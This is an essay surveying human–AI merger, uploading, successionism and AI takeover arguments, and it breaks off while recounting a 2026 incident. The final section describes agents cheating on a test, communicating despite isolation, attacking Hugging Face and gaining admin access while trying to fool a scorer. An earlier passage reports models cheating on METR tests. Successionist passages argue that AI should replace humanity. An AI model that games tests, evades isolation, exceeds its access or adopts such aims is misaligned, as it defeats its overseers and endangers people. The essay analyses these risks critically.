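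Firms could go through the process much faster. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce, since a successful bakery just gets bigger or attracts imitators. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. A clinic, for example, might keep its routines, knowledge, staff training and way of making decisions in one AI system. The owners could copy the system to another city, where it would recruit and train new people, and the new clinic would closely resemble its parent. Clinics that copied themselves well would become more common, so the market would select among composites of business and AI. Franchises already use manuals to copy a business, but an AI system could also interview applicants and detect when a branch stopped following its procedures.

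The outlook for the staff is poor. Rainey expects these firms to select, train and keep people insofar as they comply with the AI's routines. The firms also don't produce their staff as offspring. A clinic hires its nurses from the general population and can replace all of them and carry on. If a machine could do a nurse's work, the next clinic could open without nurses. The version of the merger that could happen quickly therefore lacks the shared reproduction that would have protected people.

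### The mitochondrion and the tumour

Complex cells, the kind that make up animals, plants and fungi, began as a partnership between two microbes. One, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. The mitochondrion has lost most of its genes and works under the nucleus's control.

Rainey takes this as a warning. In every known transition the parts lose autonomy, and nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that began the transition will control the result. Once selection acts on the composite, the origin of each part does not matter. Control could go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, which need not be the biological one. Humans could end up like mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate role", even though they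 created AI.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a future imagined by Rainey and Hochberg in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. The human role would be close to that of mitochondria in a cell. Hochberg says such a change need not be threatening, because many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But that stability belongs to the whole. If humans took the mitochondrion's place, AI would make the decisions that matter, which is machine rule even if the humans were comfortable.

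"Essential" may also be too hopeful. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska et al., 2016) describes a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut that has no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them. It now gets its energy another way, and genes acquired from bacteria do the other job it would have needed mitochondria for. Such losses are extremely rare, which is somewhat reassuring. But they happened without anyone trying to invent a substitute, and many companies are trying to invent substitutes for human workers.

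A lineage that begins inside another may never merge with it. Rainey's contrasting example is transmissible cancer. An ordinary tumour dies with its host, but in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have escaped the body's controls and now spread between animals, accumulating mutations and evolving as separate lineages. Although these cells came from the tissues of animals like those they now infect, they still harm their hosts.

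Rainey doesn't think a product of our own lineage must turn out like a cancer. Experiments with microbes show that mutant cells that exploit a group can also become the means by which the group reproduces, much as eggs and sperm do for an animal. But the comparison with cancer may understate the danger. A tumour that killed every dog would die with the last one, but machines that could power and repair themselves wouldn't need a host.

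Even a successful merger of this kind might not create one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg by asking what else a human–AI composite would need to be a single cognitive individual. Aphids and the bacteria inside them form one evolutionary unit, but nobody thinks they share thoughts. People who want to share thoughts with machines have mostly looked to technology instead of evolution.

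### Why Kurzweil and Musk want to merge

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known case for merging. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry. The fifth is the merger of human and machine intelligence. Kurzweil argues that computing power grows exponentially while the biological brain hardly changes, so once people add machine parts to their minds, those parts will soon do most of the thinking. On this view, humans can't lose a contest with the machines, because the machines will be part of them. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to link it to outside computers in the 2030s. He dates the "singularity", an irreversible turning point, to 2045, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

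*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023) calls his dates obsolete, arguing that we are still far from understanding the brain, let alone simulating it. That criticism is fair for his brain forecasts, but his AI forecasts have been much more accurate. This is a problem for his argument because he expected the two technologies to advance together.

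Elon Musk's argument is more defensive. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink, Vance explains that Silicon Valley uses "the Merge" for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Musk thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a brain and a computer each second. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. A computer can send trillions of bits per second, so to an AI we would seem as slow as trees. He hopes a faster connection would keep AI tied to what people want.

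A faster connection to AI wouldn't achieve everything Musk hopes it would. It could let a person tell an AI what they want sooner and in more detail, but the AI would still need a reason to do it, so the connection wouldn't by itself give the person control.

### Brain implants in 2026

Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis, has one of the best-documented brain implants. In 2023 a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that coordinates speech, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). When Harrell tries to speak, software turns the signals from the electrodes into words, and he can also control a computer cursor.

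*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that the trial participant used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and judged 92% of them at least mostly correct. In formal tests, the software identified more than 99% of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000.

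That is impressive for a man whose own speech is very hard to understand, but it is much slower than ordinary conversation. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's target for conversational speed as 140 words a minute. Typing with a brain implant is slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute by trying to move their fingers.

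Neuralink claims typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, also reports that several participants have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10. Paradromics, a competitor, claims in *Think Fast* that its device exceeds 200 bits per second, but the figure is the company's own and comes from a benchmark it designed.

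Very few people have implanted brain-computer interfaces. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that counted 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another that used broader criteria and counted 214 patients. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and no health authority has approved its device. Deep brain stimulation, which treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses, has helped more than 244,000 patients, according to *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Surgeons can therefore implant electrodes in a great many people, but reaching that number took decades, and those patients were ill.

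Healthy people would have to accept surgery for a smaller benefit than patients get. Xing and colleagues report on the safety of the implants used in BrainGate, a long-running American trial programme, in 14 participants followed from 2004 to 2021. Investigators attributed 68 adverse events to the device, about two for each year that a person had it. Six were serious, and about half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the connector. No participant had an infection deep in the head that needed hospital treatment.

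Implants can also stop being useful. For more than three years, a woman in Utrecht could start a conversation only by using hers. After seven and a half years she could no longer control it reliably, although nobody found a technical fault.

So far, implants restore abilities that people have lost. Contrary Research says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe. The nearest thing to the Merge is probably a test in which a participant used his implant to give commands to the AI agent Grok, which can then carry out tasks on his computer (Chip.pl, *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować*, 2026). Only one person has tried this, and Neuralink hasn't published figures for its speed or reliability.

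The first Neuralink patient, Noland Arbaugh, has an implant that records signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and software uses them to move a cursor. He can use the implant to reach a chatbot, the same one that other people reach with a keyboard. Vance's statement that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" is therefore an exaggeration.

### Whether implants could keep up

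Nick Bostrom doubted this approach in *Superintelligence* (2014), before Neuralink existed. He argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and people are limited by how fast the brain can make sense of that information. More data would help only if the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved, and those parts make up nearly the whole brain. An implant that could do so much would be an artificial general intelligence, which engineers could just as well house outside the body.

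Output seems to have a similar limit. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. Neuralink's results fit this estimate, because its fastest participants perform about as well as people using a mouse. If hands were the bottleneck, an implant that bypassed them should do much better. These results aren't conclusive, since the implants are still crude and moving a cursor is a narrow task. Paradromics' figure of 200 bits per second doesn't refute the estimate, because it describes how much information the device can carry, which could be far more than anyone can deliberately send.

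Bostrom's argument is a serious problem for Musk and a stranger one for Kurzweil, who agrees that the machine part would eventually do nearly all the thinking. If it does, the biological part contributes little, and a rival could save money by leaving it out. Implants may still be well worth having, since they could give people better memories or a more pleasant way to use AI, but they wouldn't make people necessary to it.

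### Uploaded minds

A person who continued entirely as software would have no slow biological part. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of such a future in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls an uploaded mind an "em", short for emulation. Making an em requires a brain scan and a model of how each type of brain cell behaves. Nobody has to understand how the brain produces thought, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read.

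Hanson then applies ordinary economics. Ems are easy to copy, so employers copy the best workers, and most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Because there is always another copy willing to work, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy might double every month or so. Biological humans can't compete for jobs, so they retire, and those who have investments live on them. The whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar, though it would feel like millennia to a fast em. Hanson doesn't claim to know what comes after it.

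He presents this as a forecast, not as something to wish for. In its favour, every step after the first em follows from familiar economic incentives. But it offers biological humans little security, because they would depend on the ems to respect property rights through enormous change. The merged beings would be billions of copies of a few hundred people, with almost everyone else left out.

The weak point in this argument is that Hanson expected emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI could do most human jobs, which now looks unlikely. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each cell behaves. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that engineers who had learned only part of how the brain works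 might use that knowledge to build brain-like AI before anyone could copy a whole person. AI could then speed up research on uploading, but by that time employers might have no use for ems, because they could run software designed for the job.

### Whether the copy is the person

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern. The matter in a body is replaced over the years while the pattern persists, so a pattern that continued in a computer could be the same person. Susan Schneider rejects this in *Artificial You* (2019). Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain without harming her, and a computer runs the resulting upload. The upload remembers her childhood and insists that it is her, but she is still sitting in the chair. The two can now go to different places and learn different things, so they are separate individuals and can't both be the woman who sat down. She has an obvious claim to be the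 original. The upload would have been exactly the same if the scan had killed her, and it's hard to see how her death could have turned it into her.

Schneider also objects to the idea that a mind is a program. A mind may run a program, but it is a particular thing that exists in a particular place and makes things happen, while a program is abstract, like an equation, and many machines can run it at once.

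Kurzweil's supporters can reply that the change could be gradual. If surgeons replaced a few neurons at a time with chips that did the same work, a second person would never appear. This avoids the problem of the woman in the chair, and it's the best argument for merging. Schneider answers that we don't know whether chips can support consciousness. If they can't, the patient's experience could fade while their behaviour stayed the same. Nobody has done anything close to this operation, so the question remains open.

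Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, would say that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right kind of psychological connection to the person, even if they are not the same person. An upload might qualify, so people who accept this view could rationally choose to upload even if Schneider is right about identity.

The dispute wouldn't prevent Hanson's future, because a few hundred volunteers would be enough to populate it, but it does affect what kind of future it would be. A world of uploads alone is a merged hybrid if Kurzweil is right, but if Schneider is right, the people who uploaded themselves died, and the world would be a machine-only outcome whose machines remember being human. For related reasons, the philosopher Émile Torres counts some mergers as a form of human extinction. The uploads couldn't settle the question from memory, because they would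 remember going in for the scan and waking up afterwards either way.

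## The case for machines as humanity's successors

Some people expect machines to replace humanity without any merger, and some of them look forward to it. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, even if humans go extinct. It is a value judgement, separate from the forecast that machines will replace humans, and someone can accept either and reject the other. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a big AI company who thought a superintelligent AI, with luck a benevolent one, would end up ruling everyone permanently. The employee said this wasn't the outcome he preferred, though he feared human extinction more. Conversely, a successionist could consistently think that machines deserve to inherit the Earth but doubt that they ever will.

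### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the forecast its classic form in *Mind Children* (1988). His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Culture, the knowledge that people pass on outside their genes, now changes much faster than genes do.
2. Computers will improve until they can do everything a human brain does.
3. Machines will then become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
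4. Culture will no longer need human bodies, and the machines that carry it will outcompete people.

Moravec took his model from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals that copied their own patterns. In his account, some crystals began to use carbon-based molecules, which eventually became able to copy themselves and replaced the clay. Moravec thought humans were now in the position of the clay. The analogy illustrates his forecast but doesn't support it, because nobody has shown that life began this way.

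The second premise has held up well. Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs, scaled up to the whole brain, and estimated that it performs about 10 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030, and good graphics cards for video games passed it years ago. Other estimates for the brain are much higher, and speed alone doesn't make a computer intelligent, but he was right about the trend. The third premise has held up less well because, as Moravec himself noticed, board games are easy for computers, while walking and grasping, which any toddler can manage, are very hard. Even a machine that can prove theorems will depend on people if it can't do physical work such as replacing its own cooling fan.

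The last premise is the weakest, because losing a competition is different from dying out. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for about twenty years, and people still play chess. Competition kills the loser only when the winner takes something the loser needs, such as land or energy. Moravec didn't think violence was necessary, and compared the machines to grown children and humanity to aged parents who quietly fade away. But parents die of old age whether or not their children do well, and a species doesn't age, so something else would have to end it.

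Moravec also described how people might move their own minds into machines, so his forecast covers a human-machine hybrid as well as a machine-only outcome, and we can't tell from it which to expect.

### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards), offers a shorter argument that needs no theory about the origin of life. He gave it in 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast:

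1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is more or less inevitable.

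The argument needs its first premise because a united humanity could decide to stop developing AI. But countries can restrain a technology without a world government, as they did with CFCs. AI would be much harder to restrain because it is far more profitable and has no obvious substitute, so the premise makes a halt unlikely but not impossible.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that intelligence brings power, which has the least support. Among people the two are only loosely linked, and many brilliant physicists have worked for politicians who couldn't follow their equations. The link is much stronger between species, as with chimpanzees, which survive where humans let them. The premise is plausible because a superintelligence might differ from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees. But chimpanzees didn't design humans and had no chance to influence what humans would want,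 while AI developers at least have a chance to influence the goals of their systems. Sutton calls all four steps "clear and sure to happen", which is too strong for this one.

Even if all four premises are true, they only show who will hold power. That could be machines, or augmented humans who have merged with them. A machine-only outcome needs a fifth premise, that whoever holds power will kill the remaining humans or let them die out, and Sutton doesn't supply it.

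He does raise a difficulty for any planet of machines. An AI with spare computing power could enlarge itself, or send a copy of itself to learn something on the other side of the world and report back. But the copy might return with viruses or hidden goals, and the AI could corrupt its own mind by absorbing what the copy had learned. Machines trying to avoid this would be careful about what they accepted from one another. A machine world might then be as divided as the human one, and it would be a planetary intelligence only if its members still managed to act together.

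### Old minds in the universe

Astrobiologists reach a similar forecast by thinking about other planets. Steven Dick, who was later NASA's chief historian, made the argument in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003). SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In outline:

1. If other intelligent species exist, some could be billions of years older than ours.
2. Technological civilisations can last a very long time.
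3. In the long run culture changes a species more than biology does, and any society that can improve its intelligence will do so.

Old civilisations would therefore have moved from biological to artificial intelligence, and most of the old minds in the universe would be machines. Dick calls such a universe "postbiological". In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2024) notes that many researchers now expect any extraterrestrial intelligence we meet to be a machine.

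Nobody has found a single example, so the third premise generalises from one species that hasn't yet made the change. Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't show that young civilisations tend to become machines. In many old towns the oldest buildings are stone because most of the wooden houses burned down or rotted, not because wooden houses tend to turn into stone ones. Similarly, suppose 99 out of 100 civilisations destroy themselves and the last one becomes a civilisation of machines that endures for a billion years. Nearly all old minds would then be machines, as Dick says, but a young civilisation like ours should still expect to collapse.

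Garrett suggests that AI may explain why astronomers have detected no signals from other civilisations. He argues that rival groups will turn AI into a weapon before it becomes superintelligent, and that automated decisions could escalate a conflict faster than anybody intended. The result might be a nuclear war that ends both biological and artificial civilisation. A species that survived this stage might face a superintelligence that regarded it as a nuisance and released a deadly virus. Spreading to several planets would offer some protection, but AI is advancing much faster than space travel.

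He estimates that a civilisation sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years, and puts this figure into the Drake equation, a formula for the number of such civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time. With optimistic values for how often life and intelligence arise, the equation reduces to:

N ≈ 0.01 × L

Here L is the number of years that a civilisation broadcasts and N is the number of civilisations broadcasting now. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is only one or two, and present surveys would have little chance of finding them. If L is a billion years, N is 10 million.

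Of the two disasters Garrett describes, a war that destroys both the machines and their makers explains the silence better than a superintelligence that kills its makers and carries on. In the second case the machines survive, and Garrett himself says that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. His argument therefore favours collapse over a machine-only outcome, unless the machines keep quiet. It may not favour either, because Garrett reports that biologists would put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower than his optimistic values. If they are right, there may be nobody else in the Galaxy, in which case the silence has nothing to do with AI.

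Garrett also doubts that merging with machines would make biological beings worth keeping. He finds it hard to see what AI would gain in the long term from a hybrid form, because bodies need complicated maintenance, process little information, decline quickly and cope badly with harsh environments. Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from brain implants. If both are right, neither AI nor healthy people have a strong practical reason to merge. But Garrett's point matters only if the machines decide, since people who were still in control could choose to merge whether or not AI benefited.

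### Why some people would welcome it

The philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacing humanity in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the principle that if we can give future generations a much better world by making a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do so. He then assumes that people will soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. These beings could have better lives than ours, but they would need resources that humans are using. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them.

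Replacing humanity wouldn't require killing anyone, since a generation could choose to have no children. If the land and energy that keep one family comfortable could support ten artificial people, all happier than anyone in the family, Shiller's principle would favour the ten over the family.

The loss may be much larger than Shiller allows. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that no one would live after them. A doctor engaged in a long search for a cancer cure, for example, would have no future patients. Shiller could reply that artificial beings would take over many human projects, such as mathematics, though not the search for a cure. He also counts the happiness of beings who don't yet exist as a reason to create them. Many philosophers reject this. They think it is good to make existing people happy,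 but that nobody suffers a loss by never being born, so the ten artificial people have no claim on the family's land.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than anyone to organise people around the idea. His essay *A Worthy Successor* defines such a successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In his view, it should be conscious and able to keep gaining new powers. He calls these powers "potentia", which includes anything that helps a living thing persist, from a tortoise's shell to a physicist's mathematics. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises the argument as a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar and, despite abandoning that view, still finds the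 arguments compelling.

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes hearing Faggella speak at a symposium in New York in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that humanity carries consciousness like a torch, and asked whether we should let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel it would be fine if humans didn't survive. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI had learned from human writing.

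Samuel says the view is becoming highly influential, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement with the organiser, and some of those present disagreed, including Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Still, the idea has had powerful supporters for some time. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", its founder Guillaume Verdon has written.

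The British philosopher Nick Land welcomed the idea of machine successors as early as the 1990s, and an Aeon essay by Vincent Lê brought his work back into discussion in June 2026. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) reports that Land thinks capitalism is uniquely suited to replacing the human species with an artificial superintelligence. According to Lê, quoted in Mind Matters (2026), Land finds this joyous because he is committed to knowing reality, not to making human life better. The objection that machines might be unhappy therefore doesn't undermine his view, but the view gives people who care about welfare no reason to share his joy.

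### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a possible future economy, far richer and more intricate than ours, in which nobody is conscious, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Shiller and Faggella would have to count this as a failure, because Shiller wants better lives and Faggella wants conscious life to continue. A machine-only world without consciousness could have the same power stations and exactly the same messages as one with billions of happy lives.

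Nobody knows how to tell these worlds apart. Asking the machines wouldn't settle it, because an AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead examined AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate among the systems of that time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and Schneider thinks we don't know whether it is. Consciousness alone also wouldn't make a successor worthy, since a conscious machine could be miserable.

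A successionist who takes seriously the possibility that machines feel nothing has a strong reason to wait. Replacing humanity with such machines would be a permanent mistake. If machines could flourish for millions of years, taking another century to find out whether they feel anything would give up very little of that time.

Samuel objects more generally that value is always value to someone, that no one assigns it from a cosmic vantage point, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to Faggella's appeal to the cosmos. It's less effective against Shiller, because the lives of conscious machines would also be valuable to them. Anyone who rejects his argument has to explain why the interests of existing people should come before those of beings we might create, and the best reason may be that existing people can object.

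### The people who didn't agree to it

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that could replace people, and that nobody would if they had the chance. It says companies ask the public how to adjust these systems, but not whether to build them. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the article's charge that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI and says that democratic processes must govern AI. But the objection about consent applies fully to anyone who does want machines to replace people. Even Shiller's gentlest version, in which people stop having children, would need the agreement of more than eight billion people. Some would certainly refuse, and somebody would have to override them to complete the plan.

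Sutton accepts part of this. On the podcast he said that change should be voluntary. He also said that most people have never had much influence over governments or atom bombs, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first. The lack of influence is real, but it doesn't give anyone permission to make things worse. His wish for voluntary change also fits badly with his forecast, because if succession is inevitable, refusing it would make no difference.

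In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". This value claim doesn't follow from the forecast, just as the fact that most people will outlive their parents doesn't mean they should welcome their parents' deaths.

Sutton gave better reasons on the podcast. He said that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, and that the universe was entering a new stage. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. People create intelligent beings by having children, without understanding how they work, whereas a designer could understand an intelligence and change it. But developers train present AI systems and often can't explain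 what they do, so in Sutton's terms these systems are closer to children than to designed things.

A new stage can also be worse than the one before. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and said that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered. Even if we think of AIs as our descendants, he said, we would worry about handing power to descendants who were Nazis. Sutton replied that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". That is a reason to look for something better, but it doesn't show that machines would provide it.

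Most experts who disagree about AI agree that human extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is manageable and Roman Yampolskiy thinks the problem of control is unsolvable, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Successionists reject this shared premise, so evidence about how fast AI is improving won't resolve the argument with them. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about 42% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts, so a listener can easily miss the value judgement that accompanies a confident forecast of succession.

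People may hold the two claims together for psychological reasons. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideas presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve that pain. This is plausible, but it can't show that successionism is false. Other beliefs about AI are also comforting, such as the belief that it will never amount to much or that we will all merge with it.

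### The dispute over the word "successionism"

The word "successionism" began to reach a wider public during 2026. Samuel used it in Vox in May, and the statistician Olle Häggström wrote a Substack essay about it. In October Émile Torres complained that both were drawing attention to only half of the problem. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism also expect biological humanity to end. Torres says they want to become the machines themselves, through enhancement and uploading, rather than have separate machines displace us.

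Torres divides this programme into two steps. The first is to create or become a posthuman species, and the second is to let it replace humanity. Someone who accepts only the first holds what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which ordinary humans live on beside the posthumans. Torres thinks this is wholly implausible, because no one would have a reason to keep biological humans once they were useless in every field and still consuming resources that the posthumans could use for something they valued more.

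Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is Torres's main example. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could successfully merge with AI. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) He thought merging was probably the best case. The article concludes that merging would also mean human extinction. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* notes that merging, for Altman, could mean anything from close friendship with a chatbot to uploading. Only some of these mergers would leave no biological humans. The Nation's article also notes that Altman has since said OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

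Musk used the same image in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us. Musk also founded a brain-implant company to keep people connected to AI, which suggests how easily someone can move between the two camps. The investor Peter Thiel's statements are hard to place in either. When an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive, he hesitated and then said yes. According to Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, he then said he wanted people to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, so he and his interviewer may have meant different things by survival.

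Torres is right that "successionism" leaves these people out, but the broader label "pro-extinctionism" confuses what people want with what Torres thinks will happen to them. Someone who hopes to upload and sincerely wants everyone else to live on as before might be naive about the result, but they don't favour extinction. Torres's argument for the second step is also an incomplete forecast, because someone who has no use for you won't always get rid of you.

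A related term, "handoverism", means planning to let AIs take charge. *Being Against Handoverism* covers the argument over whether AI companies are quietly doing this. Handing over control could leave everybody alive under machine rule, so a person can support it without wanting machines to replace humanity.

A future of merged human-AI hybrids can end with no biological humans, just as a machine-only future can, which weakens the contrast between the two. For someone who mainly wants human beings with bodies and families to continue, such a hybrid future could be nearly as bad as extinction.

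Some successionists also weaken the contrast by treating machines that were never people as a continuation of humanity. Sutton says we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring. The researcher at the New York symposium thought that learning from human writing was enough. That standard is too weak, because a person who leaves a diary still dies.

Torres's objection doesn't touch the networked hybrid, which can't exist without living people.

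## The case that humans could die out against their will

Most people don't want machines to replace humanity, but that may not prevent it. Writers who fear this outcome describe two main routes. In the first, a company loses control of a very capable AI, which takes over and kills everyone. In the second, people gradually hand over jobs and decisions to AI until they no longer have the money or power to get what they need to live.

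### The argument from loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the best-known case for the sudden route in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, and "it" is a superintelligent AI developed with anything like today's methods. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend.
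2. Whatever its goals are, an AI can usually pursue them better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off.
3. An AI far more capable than people would win a conflict with them.
4. People would then die as a side effect of what the AI did, even if it had nothing against them.

Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour earns high scores, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. Two systems with different goals can earn the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to foods rich in energy, but people later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste and contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI's goals could match its makers' wishes during training and depart from them once the AI has more options. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

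Critics can point out that chatbots mostly do what people ask. Chatbots have learned from a huge amount of human writing, including what people think of liars and murderers, and developers can correct the faults they find, whereas nobody was checking evolution's results. But a model can know what people want without wanting it too. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found that models cheated on its tests even though they knew users didn't want this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can correct an AI only while it is too weak to stop them, so they may get no second try with a superintelligent one. The cheating is a good reason to think that training is unreliable, but a weaker reason to think that it would produce an AI with very different aims from its makers', since a model that cheats on tests may still want most of what its makers want.

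More money and computing power would help an AI pursue very different goals, such as curing malaria or calculating the digits of pi. An AI with either goal could not continue if somebody switched it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because different goals lead to the same intermediate aims.

An AI won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it, though. A program that books flights can do its job without a power station, and companies could build only programs that finish a task and stop. But customers will pay more for an AI that can work on a hard problem for weeks without giving up, so companies train AI to persist. A persistent system that gets stuck can find a use for almost anything it can reach.

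### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of several of its models during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release was mainly responsible.

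METR (2026), working with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own task. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents did all of this to pass a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers they had obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. Their most common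 reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

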